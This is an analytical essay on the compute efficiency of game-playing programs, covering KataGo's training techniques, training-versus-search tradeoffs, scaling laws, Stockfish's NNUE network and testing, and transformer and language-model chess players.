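| Technique | Useful outside Go? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search sizes | Yes | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts with target pruning | Yes | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Yes | 1.60 |
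| Predicting the opponent's reply | Yes | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Only the principle | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | No | 1.55 |

**Varied search sizes** help because the value and policy outputs need different data. The value output gets only one result to learn from per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output improves only when the search finds a better move than the network's first choice, which takes a large search. For most of the run, KataGo searched 1,000 playouts on a random quarter of its turns and 200 on the others, and it trained only on positions from the large searches. This averages 400 playouts a move, so the same compute produces 2.5 times as many games as using 1,000 every time, but 62.5% as many fully searched positions. In Wu's tests, the mixture outperformed fixed sizes of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts.

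**Forced playouts** help KataGo discover unexpected moves. Like AlphaZero, KataGo adds random noise to the move probabilities, but the search would otherwise drop a move favored by the noise if its first evaluation was poor. KataGo so gives each move it has started to explore at least √(2*PN*) playouts, where *P* is the move's probability after the noise and *N* is the number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 2% gets at least six of the first 1,000 playouts.

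Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to imitate the visits wasted on them. KataGo subtracts those visits from the training target unless the search showed the move to be good.

**Global pooling** gives the network information from the whole board, while ordinary layers combine information only from neighboring points. At a few places in its network, KataGo calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This matters in Go because of ko, a rule that stops a player from immediately recapturing a stone. The player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, so a fight in one corner can depend on the position in the opposite corner.

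**Predicting ownership and score** gives the network more to learn from each game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, training cannot locate the mistake from the result alone. KataGo also predicts who will own each of the 361 points at the end, so the largest errors appear in the misjudged corner and training corrects the network there. These exact targets exist only in Go, but Wu suggests using the same approach wherever a result depends on parts that a program can predict separately.

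The Go-specific inputs mark features such as ladders, a type of forced capture that can run across the board. The network could learn to recognize these features without the inputs, but it would take longer.

The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones for a factor of 2.6, so a developer working on another game could expect to keep a good part of the saving.

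The gap between 9.1 and 50 is still more than a factor of five. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. KataGo also started with a small network that took only 4% as much compute to evaluate as its final one, whereas ELF's final network was the size of KataGo's largest. Multiplying the factors is also an approximation, because if two techniques partly solve the same problem, removing one at a time makes both look less valuable than they are.

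### Training with very few playouts

Self-play takes nearly all of the training compute, so smaller searches are an obvious way to reduce it. AlphaZero cannot shrink its searches very far, because it trains the network to match the share of search visits each move receives. With eight playouts, a single visit changes a move's share by 12.5 percentage points, and the resulting target may be worse than the network's original probabilities.

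DeepMind's Gumbel MuZero, from 2022, changes how the program uses a small number of playouts. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Gumbel AlphaZero, the version for games with known rules. The program first draws a few different candidate moves at random, favoring those the network rates as probable. It then gives each candidate the same number of playouts, drops the weaker half and repeats until one move is left. With 16 playouts and four candidates, each candidate gets two playouts, and the best two then get four more each.

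Gumbel AlphaZero builds its training targets from the estimated values of the moves instead of visit shares. The estimates come from search for the moves it tried and from the value network for the others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting policy is provably better than the network's own, which is unusual for a variant of MCTS. The proof assumes accurate value estimates, which a network in training does not always provide.

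*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) tested a related method on 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with random new tiles, and found that the method learned well with only two playouts a move. AlphaZero used 800 in training, but switching to two would cut the total compute for chess or Go by much less than a factor of 400. Each search would reveal far less about a position, so the network would need more games to learn as much.

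### Exchanging training for search

Developers can also use less training and more search, or the reverse, to reach the same playing strength. In Jones's experiments with Hex on a 9×9 board, ten times more training made up for about 15 times less search.

Suppose a network trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP needs to search 225 nodes per move to reach a certain strength, at 10 million FLOP per node. If the network stays the same size, Jones's rule gives the following figures.

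| Training compute | Nodes per move | Compute per move | Moves needed to repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 225 | 2.25 billion FLOP | – |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 15 | 150 million FLOP | 4.3 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1 | 10 million FLOP | 640 million |

Increasing training from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and saves 2.1 billion FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute after 4.3 million moves. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much extra compute and saves only 140 million FLOP per move. A developer who wants to play one match should stop at 10¹⁵ FLOP, while a program that thousands of people use every day might justify 10¹⁷. Beyond that, the only possible benefit of more training is a stronger program.

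Jones used about 500 GPU-hours for all of the training. A single consumer graphics card took just under three hours to reach perfect play on the 9×9 board. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones could predict the results on larger boards from those on smaller ones.

### Scaling laws and the size of the network

In Jones's tests, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws a count of random numbers proportional to their compute and the highest number wins.

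Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found smaller gains in two other games. They trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They expressed Elo as a playing strength *γ* = 10^(Elo/400), which makes a player with twice the strength win two games for every loss. With networks of the best size for each budget, strength grew with training compute *C* as

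*γ* ∝ *C*^0.55

in both games. Ten times the compute therefore added 220 points, less than half as many as in Hex. They could not explain the difference, but suggest that it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones increased both depth and width and they increased only width.

When they trained each network until it stopped improving, strength grew with its number of parameters *N* as roughly *N*^0.88. Setting the two expressions in proportion gives the best network size for a given budget:

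*N* ∝ *C*^(0.55/0.88) ≈ *C*^0.63.

With ten times the compute, a developer should use a network about four times larger and put the rest into more training. For a fixed amount of compute, training should stop while the network is still improving, because by then a larger network would gain more from the same compute.

By this rule, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. Neumann and Gros find some support in DeepMind's training curves, which flatten long before training ends. But they extrapolated from simple games and tiny networks of a different design, and they acknowledge the rule may not apply to chess or Go. A smaller network also has an advantage during play, because the program can search more positions in the same time.

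In KataGo's 2020 run, the final 40-block network was 274 points stronger than a 20-block network when both searched the same number of positions. But the larger network takes twice as much compute per position, and an estimate on KataGo's training site puts the value of doubling the speed at 150 to 250 points. At equal thinking time, the 40-block network would therefore lead by only about 25 to 125 points. This comparison covers a doubling in size, not a hundredfold increase, but it suggests that DeepMind's smaller networks lose less strength in matches than the scaling law implies.

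### Spending the savings on strength

KataGo's third major run began in December 2019 with better methods and surpassed the 19-day network after 12 to 14 days, according to KataGo's record of its runs. Stopping then would have produced a program of the same strength with less compute, but the run continued to 157 days on up to 46 GPUs. It used about 6,700 GPU-days in total, 13 times as much as the 19-day run.

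In games with 1,200 playouts a move, the final network was about 1,010 points stronger than the 2019 one. If each doubling of playouts adds 150 to 250 points, the final network could match the older one with 16 to 107 times fewer playouts. Each playout took twice as much compute, so it needed roughly 8 to 50 times less compute per move to play equally well. Jones's exchange rate predicts a factor of about 21 for 13 times the training. That falls within the range, which is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because training methods had also improved and ratings from games among KataGo's own networks may be inflated.

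In November 2020, KataGo's training moved to volunteers' computers. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a paper about opponents trained to beat the program, puts the training of KataGo's latest networks as of 2022 at over 15,000 V100 GPU-days. That is about 30 times as much as the 2019 run, but at about 41 GPU-years it is still less than ELF's 74.

The volunteer run had produced 60 million games by April 2024 and 106 million by autumn 2026, when 1,520 people had contributed. These games supplied 5.4 billion training positions, 22 times as many as in 2019. If each position had taken as much compute as in 2019, the total would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP. KataGo has used larger networks for most of this time, so the total is probably 10²³ FLOP or more, which approaches the 3 × 10²³ FLOP of AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run.

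Better network designs have continued to reduce the compute needed to reach a given strength. In January 2023, KataGo's developers released a new type of 18-block network that was about as strong as their earlier 60-block networks and faster to run. In July 2026 they released their first official version to support transformers. They describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their previous models, and began using them for self-play in late August. By mid-September they suspected that training problems were still limiting the transformers' performance.

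## Stockfish with a small neural network

KataGo and Leela need a graphics card to play at full strength, because their networks perform billions of operations on every position. In 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted a network that performs about 36,000 operations per position and runs on an ordinary processor. They kept the alpha-beta search and replaced most of the hand-written evaluation function with the network. The new version was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous one on the same hardware, although it searched half as many positions a second.

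### From shogi to chess

Yu Nasu introduced this type of network for computer shogi in 2018. Its name, NNUE, is short for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed. According to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, shogi programmers were soon using it with a search based on Stockfish's. In 2019 one of them, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. Hisayori Noda built NNUE into Stockfish 10 that year as a proof of concept, and in the summer of 2020 volunteers began training chess networks for his version.

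The networks improved within weeks. rebel13.nl's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020) lists a network from 16 July that put the program 33 points ahead of Stockfish 11 and one from 2 August that put it 99 points ahead. Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the official program on 6 August and released Stockfish 12 on 2 September.

### How the network scores a position

The network has an input for every combination of a king's square, the kind and color of another piece, and that piece's square. For example, one input is 1 if the white king is on g1 and a black knight is on f4, and 0 otherwise. There are 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 combinations for each king, and 64 inputs left over from shogi bring the total to 41,024. The first layer has two halves, one for each king, and each half turns its inputs into 256 numbers.

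A chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs in each half of this layer are 1 and the rest are 0. The program only has to add up the 256 weights for each input that is 1, which takes at most 15,360 additions for both halves. Multiplying every input by every weight would take about 42 million operations.

The program can usually skip most of these additions too, because alpha-beta search gets from one position to the next by making or taking back a single move. If a knight goes from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the weights for the knight on f3 and adds those for the knight on e5. This takes 1,024 operations across both halves. A capture changes a third input and takes 1,536 operations. When a king moves, the program has to rebuild one half entirely, because every input in that half depends on where that king stands.

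The remaining layers turn the 512 numbers into 32, then into another 32, and then into a single score. They have 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| First layer, multiplying every input | 42 million |
| First layer, adding the weights for 30 pieces | 15,360 |
| First layer, updating after an ordinary move | 1,024 |
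| Remaining layers | 34,880 |

An evaluation therefore takes about 36,000 operations after an ordinary move, or about 50,000 if the program rebuilds the whole first layer. AlphaZero's network takes about 80,000 times as many.

In this first version, updating the sums instead of recomputing them saved less than a third of the work. It saves much more in later versions, which have a far wider first layer (3,072 in later Stockfish source code, compared with 256). At that width, adding the weights for all 32 pieces (newer networks include the kings) would take about 197,000 additions, while updating the sums after an ordinary move takes about 12,000.

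The program also saves time by using small whole numbers. It stores the first layer's weights as 16-bit integers and limits the layer's results to the range from 0 to 127, so that 200 becomes 127, −30 becomes 0, and each result fits into 8 bits. Many processors have AVX2 instructions, which work on 256 bits at once, so one instruction can handle 32 of these results but only eight 32-bit floating-point numbers. An ordinary update takes 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers, which AVX2 can do in 64 instructions.

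According to Stockfish's documentation, one evaluation takes less than a microsecond. A graphics card would be slower because of the delay in starting each calculation. Graphics cards also work best on many positions at once, but alpha-beta search often needs one result before it can choose the next position.

### What the new evaluation was worth

*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) bases its 130-point figure on the developers' own tests and on games run by Chess.com. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) found no larger improvement between consecutive versions of Stockfish from 2015 to 2023.

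The network accounts for most of this gain. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new evaluation beat the old one by 93 points in 60,000 fast games. The developers then tuned the program further before the release. In one change, they went back to the hand-written evaluation for positions where one side had much more material, which made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 points.

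Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new program searches more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. The 130-point gain already includes the effect of this slowdown, because both versions had the same time to search.

In Hippke's fast games, Stockfish 3 gained about 63 Elo points each time its compute doubled. At that rate, the 130-point gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 equals about two doublings, so Stockfish 12 could match Stockfish 11 with roughly a quarter of the compute and about an eighth of the positions. The 93 points gained from the network alone correspond to a factor of 2.8 in compute.

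The factor is probably larger in longer games. The developers also ran 40,000 games with twice the time and eight search threads instead of one, which allows up to 16 times as much search. The share of draws rose from 45% to 61%, but the new evaluation's lead hardly changed, at 89 points. Since doubling the compute adds fewer points in longer searches, the old evaluation would need more doublings to make up the same lead. It would need about 80 times the compute at the 14 points per doubling that Hippke measured for Stockfish 8 near its full strength. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the lead may shrink at tournament speed.

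### From Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 19

Several other strong programs that run on ordinary processors had adopted NNUE by the time Stockfish 14.1 came out, about a year later. Stockfish's developers have since changed both the network and its training data in nearly every major release.

| Version | Change to the evaluation | Reported gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | First network | About 130 over version 11 |
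| Stockfish 13 | Retraining on billions of positions, faster code | At least 35 over version 12 |
| Stockfish 14 | Larger network, data from Leela | Not given |
| Stockfish 15 | Fourth network design | 36 over version 14 |
| Stockfish 16 | More weights, with faster code for inputs that are mostly zero | Up to 50 over version 15 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | No hand-written evaluation, small second network | Up to 27 over version 16 |
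| Stockfish 18 | Inputs for threats | Up to 46 over version 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | Inputs for pairs of pawns, no second network | Up to 44 over version 18 |

The gains come partly from improvements to the search, and they were measured in games between versions of the same program. They also do not simply add up. The developers' figures for versions 16, 17 and 18 sum to 142 points, but in Schröder's fast games version 18 was only 92 points ahead of version 15.

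Stockfish's developers give a more direct measure of compute in the release notes for version 17, which they say can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. The two releases were about three years apart, so the compute needed for that quality halved roughly every 15 months. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 it halved about every 19 months.

Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gives its network new inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Earlier networks had to infer threats from the positions of the pieces, which is hard for a network with so few layers. The new inputs take more work to update, because a single move can open or block several lines of attack. According to the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), the change made the program stronger despite the loss of speed, and the gain grew with longer thinking time. A network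 from August 2026 was also a little slower than its predecessor but played better at very long time limits, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

Lopsided positions need less exact scores, so the developers first saved time by using the hand-written evaluation for them, and from version 16.1 they used a small second network. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, uses the main network for every position, because Stockfish had played some lopsided positions poorly with the small one.

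### Training data from Leela

The first networks needed little training compute. Developers trained them on millions of positions that a program had scored with a search of moderate depth. The networks learned to predict those scores without searching, and one person or a small group could produce a strong network within days.

Since version 14, the developers have also trained Stockfish's networks on positions that Leela evaluated. They used billions of these for version 14, plus billions that Stockfish itself had scored. For Stockfish 18, they had more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations available. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

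Training the network still takes little compute. In 2021 a new program for graphics cards could train a good one in a couple of hours. Most of the compute went into producing the training data. If Leela's network were the size of AlphaZero's, scoring 100 billion positions once would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Producing those positions through self-play with 800 playouts a move, as AlphaZero did, would take about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 20 times the compute of AlphaZero's entire chess training run.

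The higher figure includes games that Leela's volunteers ran mainly to train Leela, so Stockfish's developers did not have to supply the compute for them. A team without access to such data would have to produce its own or accept a weaker network. It could still get most of the 2020 gain, since Stockfish 12 came out before the two projects began to cooperate.

Stockfish ranks above Leela, the program it learns from, in the CCRL ratings that Dionisopoulos and colleagues report. Its network is much smaller than Leela's and probably scores individual positions less accurately, but it is fast enough for Stockfish to search far more positions.

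### A billion test games a year

Stockfish's developers also use a lot of compute to decide which changes to keep. Their testing system, Fishtest, runs games on volunteers' computers. For version 15, the developers tried nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, and the volunteers' computers played about a billion games in a year.

The developers of Stockfish 11 reported that at peak times 17,466 cores played 25,600 games a minute, which is 41 core-seconds per game. At that rate, a billion games take about 1,300 core-years, or 6.5 for each change the developers kept. Version 15 gained 36 Elo points, so each point took about 36 core-years of testing. The true figure may be higher, because changes that pass the first fast games usually have to pass slower ones too.

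If a core executes three to six billion instructions a second, a year of testing takes about 1 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ instructions. That is about 1% to 2.5% of the operations in AlphaZero's chess training, but one instruction can perform up to 32 small operations, so the totals may be closer. Testing has also continued for years, and by version 16 Fishtest could use tens of thousands of cores.

### Champion strength on small devices

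NNUE saves much less compute at champion strength than at the top of the rating lists, because programs were already rated far above 2,850 without it. Stockfish 11's developers estimated that on a four-core PC their program would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or 0.18 seconds for every three minutes the champion took.

Extra compute also adds more rating points at lower strengths. In Hippke's table, doubling the number of positions added about 175 points to Stockfish 8's rating at around 2,850. An evaluation worth 130 points would therefore replace less than one doubling, reducing the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. A good evaluation may be worth more than 130 points when the search is shallow, but the experiment with Stockfish 17.1 also suggests a small saving. Stockfish 17.1 reached a rating of about 2,900 at 100 positions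 a second, while Stockfish 8 needs about 460 for champion strength at tournament pace. But Stockfish 17.1 searched only about a third as many positions a second as an older version on the same computer, which reduces the saving to a factor of about 1.6. Both estimated savings are well within the error of comparing engine ratings with human ones.

NNUE could be a disadvantage on very old processors such as the 486. The first network's 10.5 million first-layer weights take up 21 MB, but a typical 486 computer had 4 to 8 MB of memory. The processor also had no vector instructions and needed more than ten clock cycles for each multiplication. At 100 MHz, the later layers alone would have limited it to fewer than 600 evaluations a second. Hand-written evaluation avoids both problems, although programmers have since made much smaller networks.

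The same weakness appeared on modern computers when Stockfish ran in a web browser. Lichess found its browser version of Stockfish 12 unexpectedly slow with NNUE, even allowing for the lack of vector instructions. An experimental version with vector instructions was faster, but still too slow. Lichess updated anyway, because Stockfish 12 was considerably better than the previous browser version even with its network switched off.

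## Chess from transformers without search

Stockfish combines a tiny network with a very large search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) instead used a large network that does no search during play. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16 would score each possible move. The transformer earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. It uses about 10¹² FLOP to choose a move, while Stockfish plays better using far less computation.

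### How it picks a move

A transformer breaks its input into pieces called tokens and repeatedly updates each one with information from the others. Here the input has 79 tokens, of which 77 describe the position (the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights and move counters) and one names a legal move.

The network then gives a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chances between 0% and 100%. If it gives a 60% probability to a range around 55% and a 40% probability to a range around 65%, the move's expected value is 59%. The program repeats this for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest value.

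The training positions came from 10 million games people played on Lichess. Stockfish searched each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion labels. Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores into winning chances, so that a one-pawn advantage becomes a 59% chance of winning.

The researchers also tried two other designs in a 9-million-parameter network. One scores the position after each move, and the other names the best move directly, which takes one evaluation instead of 30. When all three designs learned from the same games, the main design, which scores moves, was 235 Elo points stronger than scoring positions and 492 points stronger than naming the best move. Much of this lead came from having more data, since each position provides about 30 move labels but only one label of the other kinds. With equal numbers of labels, the two scoring designs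 were about equally strong, but naming the best move was still about 250 points weaker, probably because its labels leave out how good the other moves are.

### Larger models and more data

Ruoss and colleagues trained the main design in three sizes. The Elo column below comes from a tournament among the programs, with the scale set so that the largest model's rating matches its rating against bots on Lichess.

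| Parameters | FLOP per move | Tournament Elo | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2,025 | 2,054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2,259 | 2,156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2,299 | 2,299 | 95.4% |

The first increase in size added about 60 points per doubling, and the last doubling added 40. Stockfish had a tournament rating of 2,711 with the time limit used to produce the labels. At 40 points per doubling, a transformer would have to be about a thousand times larger to match Stockfish, and the gains per doubling would probably shrink before then.

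More data also helped. When smaller networks learned from only 10,000 games, those with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, which did not happen with 100,000 or a million games. Improving the labels by giving Stockfish more time made no clear difference. A 9-million-parameter network solved 84.0% of puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per label and 83.3% when it had 500.

Memorised positions cannot explain the results, because the training data contained only 15% of the positions in new games, mostly from the opening, and about 1% of the puzzle positions. But the network depends on familiar kinds of positions. When the starting pieces were shuffled, as in Fischer random chess, the smallest model's rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

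### Compute for play and training

A network uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The largest model therefore needs

2 × 270 million × 79 × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP

per move. AlphaZero uses about the same amount when it searches 400 playouts at 3 billion FLOP each, and in the DeepMind tournament this version was 171 points stronger than the transformer. Removing the search therefore saved no compute compared with a smaller network that searches.

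Stockfish played better than the transformer with less computation. Given 1.5 seconds per move, it had a rating of 2,935. If it ran on one core that executed three to six billion instructions a second, it used 5 to 9 billion instructions per move. Even if each instruction performed 32 small operations, its total per move would be less than a quarter of the transformer's.

Training took 10 million steps with 4,096 examples each. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token, three times the figure for play, training used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half as many as AlphaZero's chess training.

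Labelling took 8,864 days of processor time, or about 24 years on one processor. A thousand processors could do it in nine days. At the same instruction rate as above, that is 2 to 5 × 10¹⁸ instructions, less than 0.1% of the operations used in training. Labelling took so little compute only because Stockfish already existed, and this count excludes the compute used to develop it.

### Whether this is chess without search

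The transformer does not search during a game, but it learned entirely from the results of searches. Each label in its training data came from a Stockfish search that probably covered tens of thousands of positions. Ruoss and colleagues call the approach amortized planning, because the searching happens once, before training, and every later game uses the results. AlphaGo Zero's network also played well without search after learning from billions of searches.

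The program also compares all its legal moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search one ply deep. It differs slightly from a real one-ply search because the network receives the current position and the name of a move, not the position that follows. The program still needs the rules of chess to list the moves, and it needs 30 evaluations instead of one.

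Stockfish also helped in some games. Because every forced checkmate has the same label of 100%, the transformer may switch between several winning plans without finishing any. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, Stockfish chose among those moves. This probably raised the program's rating, since it would have lost points by failing to finish won games, but it does not explain how the program reached winning positions.

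A network may also look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines a Leela transformer that had learned from the search results of an earlier network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override this look-ahead. If networks do look ahead this way, "without search" means only that no separate program builds a tree of moves during play.

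### What the blitz rating measures

The 2,895 rating is based on 174 games, all against people. It puts the program among grandmasters in Lichess blitz, but does not show that it would play at that level in a classical tournament. Blitz players have a few minutes each for a game. With more time, they would find more of the program's mistakes, while the program would not play any better, because it always does the same calculation.

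The difference between its two ratings supports this concern. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 596 points higher would be expected to score 97%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the difference. People often resign lost positions, while bots play on and may avoid losing because the transformer fails to complete the win. People and bots seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who studied the games described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, some of them unsound, and found that most of the losses to bots each resulted from a single tactical blunder.

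A comparison with Stockfish suggests a strength between the two ratings. With 1.5 seconds a move, Stockfish 16 was 636 points stronger than the transformer. At the speed Hippke used, Stockfish 8 would search about 1.2 million positions in that time and have a rating of around 3,200. Subtracting 636 gives the transformer a rating of about 2,570, or somewhat more because Stockfish 16 is stronger than Stockfish 8. That is above the 2,500 needed for the grandmaster title but well below champion strength. The error between engine and human ratings is about 200 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the transformer plays at grandmaster level at slow time controls.

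### Leela's transformers

DeepMind wanted to test how well a standard transformer could imitate a search program, not to build the strongest possible player. Leela's developers had already trained stronger networks. In DeepMind's tournament, a Leela network that scored the position after each legal move finished 119 points ahead of the 270-million-parameter model. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports a similar lead for Leela's newest networks on 1,000 difficult puzzles, although the Leela team tested its own networks and took DeepMind's scores from a chart.

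Monroe and Chalmers, who trained transformers for Leela, adapted the design to the chessboard. Schemes designed for text often make nearby tokens influence each other most, but a bishop on a1 can attack h8 in the far corner and not a2 next to it. Their design, Chessformer, has one token per square and learns a separate relation for each pair of squares. In tests on a small network, learning these relations raised move-prediction accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over a simpler scheme, more than the roughly 1.5 points gained by doubling the network's size.

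*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting the relations between squares change with the position. For example, one part of the network follows many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

The table compares these programs in the same units, counting each multiply-add as two FLOP and assuming 30 legal moves per position. The ratings come from separate tests, but all are on a scale where DeepMind's transformer is rated 2,299.

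| Program | Evaluations per move | FLOP per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network, favorite move | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ | 1,777 |
| Leela's convolutional network, favorite move | 1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2,096 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 30 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2,299 |
| Chessformer (2024), favorite move | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2,347 |
| Chessformer (2026), favorite move | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2,374 |
| Chessformer (2026), best-scoring move | 30 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 2,466 |
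| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2,470 |

Monroe and Chalmers claim that their 2024 network matches DeepMind's with 30 times less computation. They count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation and assume 20 legal moves. By the count in the table, the 2024 network uses 50 times less compute than DeepMind's, and the 2026 network about 84 times less. Most of the saving comes from needing one evaluation per move instead of 30. A single evaluation takes 1.7 times less compute with the 2024 network than with DeepMind's, and 2.8 times less with the 2026 network.

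The saving also excludes the compute used to generate the training data. Training the 2024 network took about 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of what DeepMind used, but the network learned from 500 million Leela games. At about 200 positions per game, 600 evaluations per position and 13 billion FLOP per evaluation, generating those games took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run used, although reusing earlier evaluations would lower the total. Monroe and Chalmers did not have to generate the games because Leela's project had already produced them for its own training, but a team starting from nothing would have to generate its own.

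The new networks also make Leela stronger when it searches. With equal thinking time, the 2026 Chessformer was 105 to 112 points ahead of a convolutional network of about the same size. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela won three TCEC events with Chessformer networks, including a cup in which it beat Stockfish in the final.

Even a small amount of search can replace a much larger network. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with only 0.8 million parameters on 5 million of DeepMind's positions. The program looks five plies ahead but follows only the three most promising moves in each position. It reached a rating above 2,500 against versions of Stockfish with limited strength, so its rating is on a different scale from those in the table. It has to evaluate every move in a position to find the best three, so a full search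 takes up to about 3,600 evaluations. With a network this small, those evaluations take about 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a third of what DeepMind's transformer uses.

### General language models

Language models can play chess even though nobody designed them for it. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays by continuing the written record of a game. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate of around 1,700 Elo for it. In DeepMind's tests against bots on Lichess, it was rated 1,755, which is 544 points below the 270-million-parameter transformer on the same scale.

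OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it has 175 billion parameters, the figure Monroe and colleagues list for GPT-3.5, each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Reading the opponent's move and writing a reply might take ten tokens, or 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP, nearly three times what DeepMind's transformer uses. Most of those parameters are there for tasks other than chess.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. One of them, OpenAI's o3, won a 2025 exhibition chess tournament for language models run by Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. Models in the tournament often chose illegal moves or made simple blunders. Newer models have since replaced o3, so the result does not show how well the best language models play now.

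In 2026, Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess data and then rewarded it for good answers. It beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tasks, such as choosing the best of five moves. The training on chess data covered 120 million tokens and took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the model's original training or the reward stage. A model of this size that writes 1,000 tokens before moving would use 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, about ten times as much as DeepMind's transformer.

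The kind of chess data used in training affected whether a model's written reasoning matched its move. Models that learned to name only the best move scored well, but after the reward stage their explanations often contradicted the moves they chose. Models that learned whole sequences of good moves scored about as well and gave more consistent explanations. Training on alpha-beta searches written out in words made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to the large share of repetitive text around the moves and scores.

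## All the systems in common units

Deep Blue's makers counted chess positions, Hippke counted positions and instructions, and the compute of DeepMind's networks is measured in FLOP. These can all be put on one scale if an instruction on an ordinary processor and a FLOP each count as one operation. Deep Blue used about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per move, while Stockfish 8 can play equally well with about 4 × 10⁸. AlphaZero would need about 3 × 10¹² operations per move to play at the same strength, after 10²² operations in training.

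The scale is crude because operations differ in size. One 64-bit instruction can check all 64 squares of a chessboard, while one operation on a first-generation TPU multiplies two 8-bit numbers. One vector instruction can handle 32 8-bit numbers, so a difference of less than about 30 times between programs that do different kinds of arithmetic may mean nothing.

### From chess chips to instructions

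Deep Blue's chips did not execute instructions, so we convert their work into the number of instructions an ordinary computer would need to do it. Hsu's estimates range from 2,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) rates the chips at 3 million MIPS, or 3 trillion instructions a second. At 200 million positions a second, that is 15,000 instructions per position, which is within Hsu's range. Three minutes at this speed comes to 5.4 × 10¹⁴ instructions. Using Hsu's lowest estimate would divide this total by 7.5, and using his highest would multiply it by 2.7.

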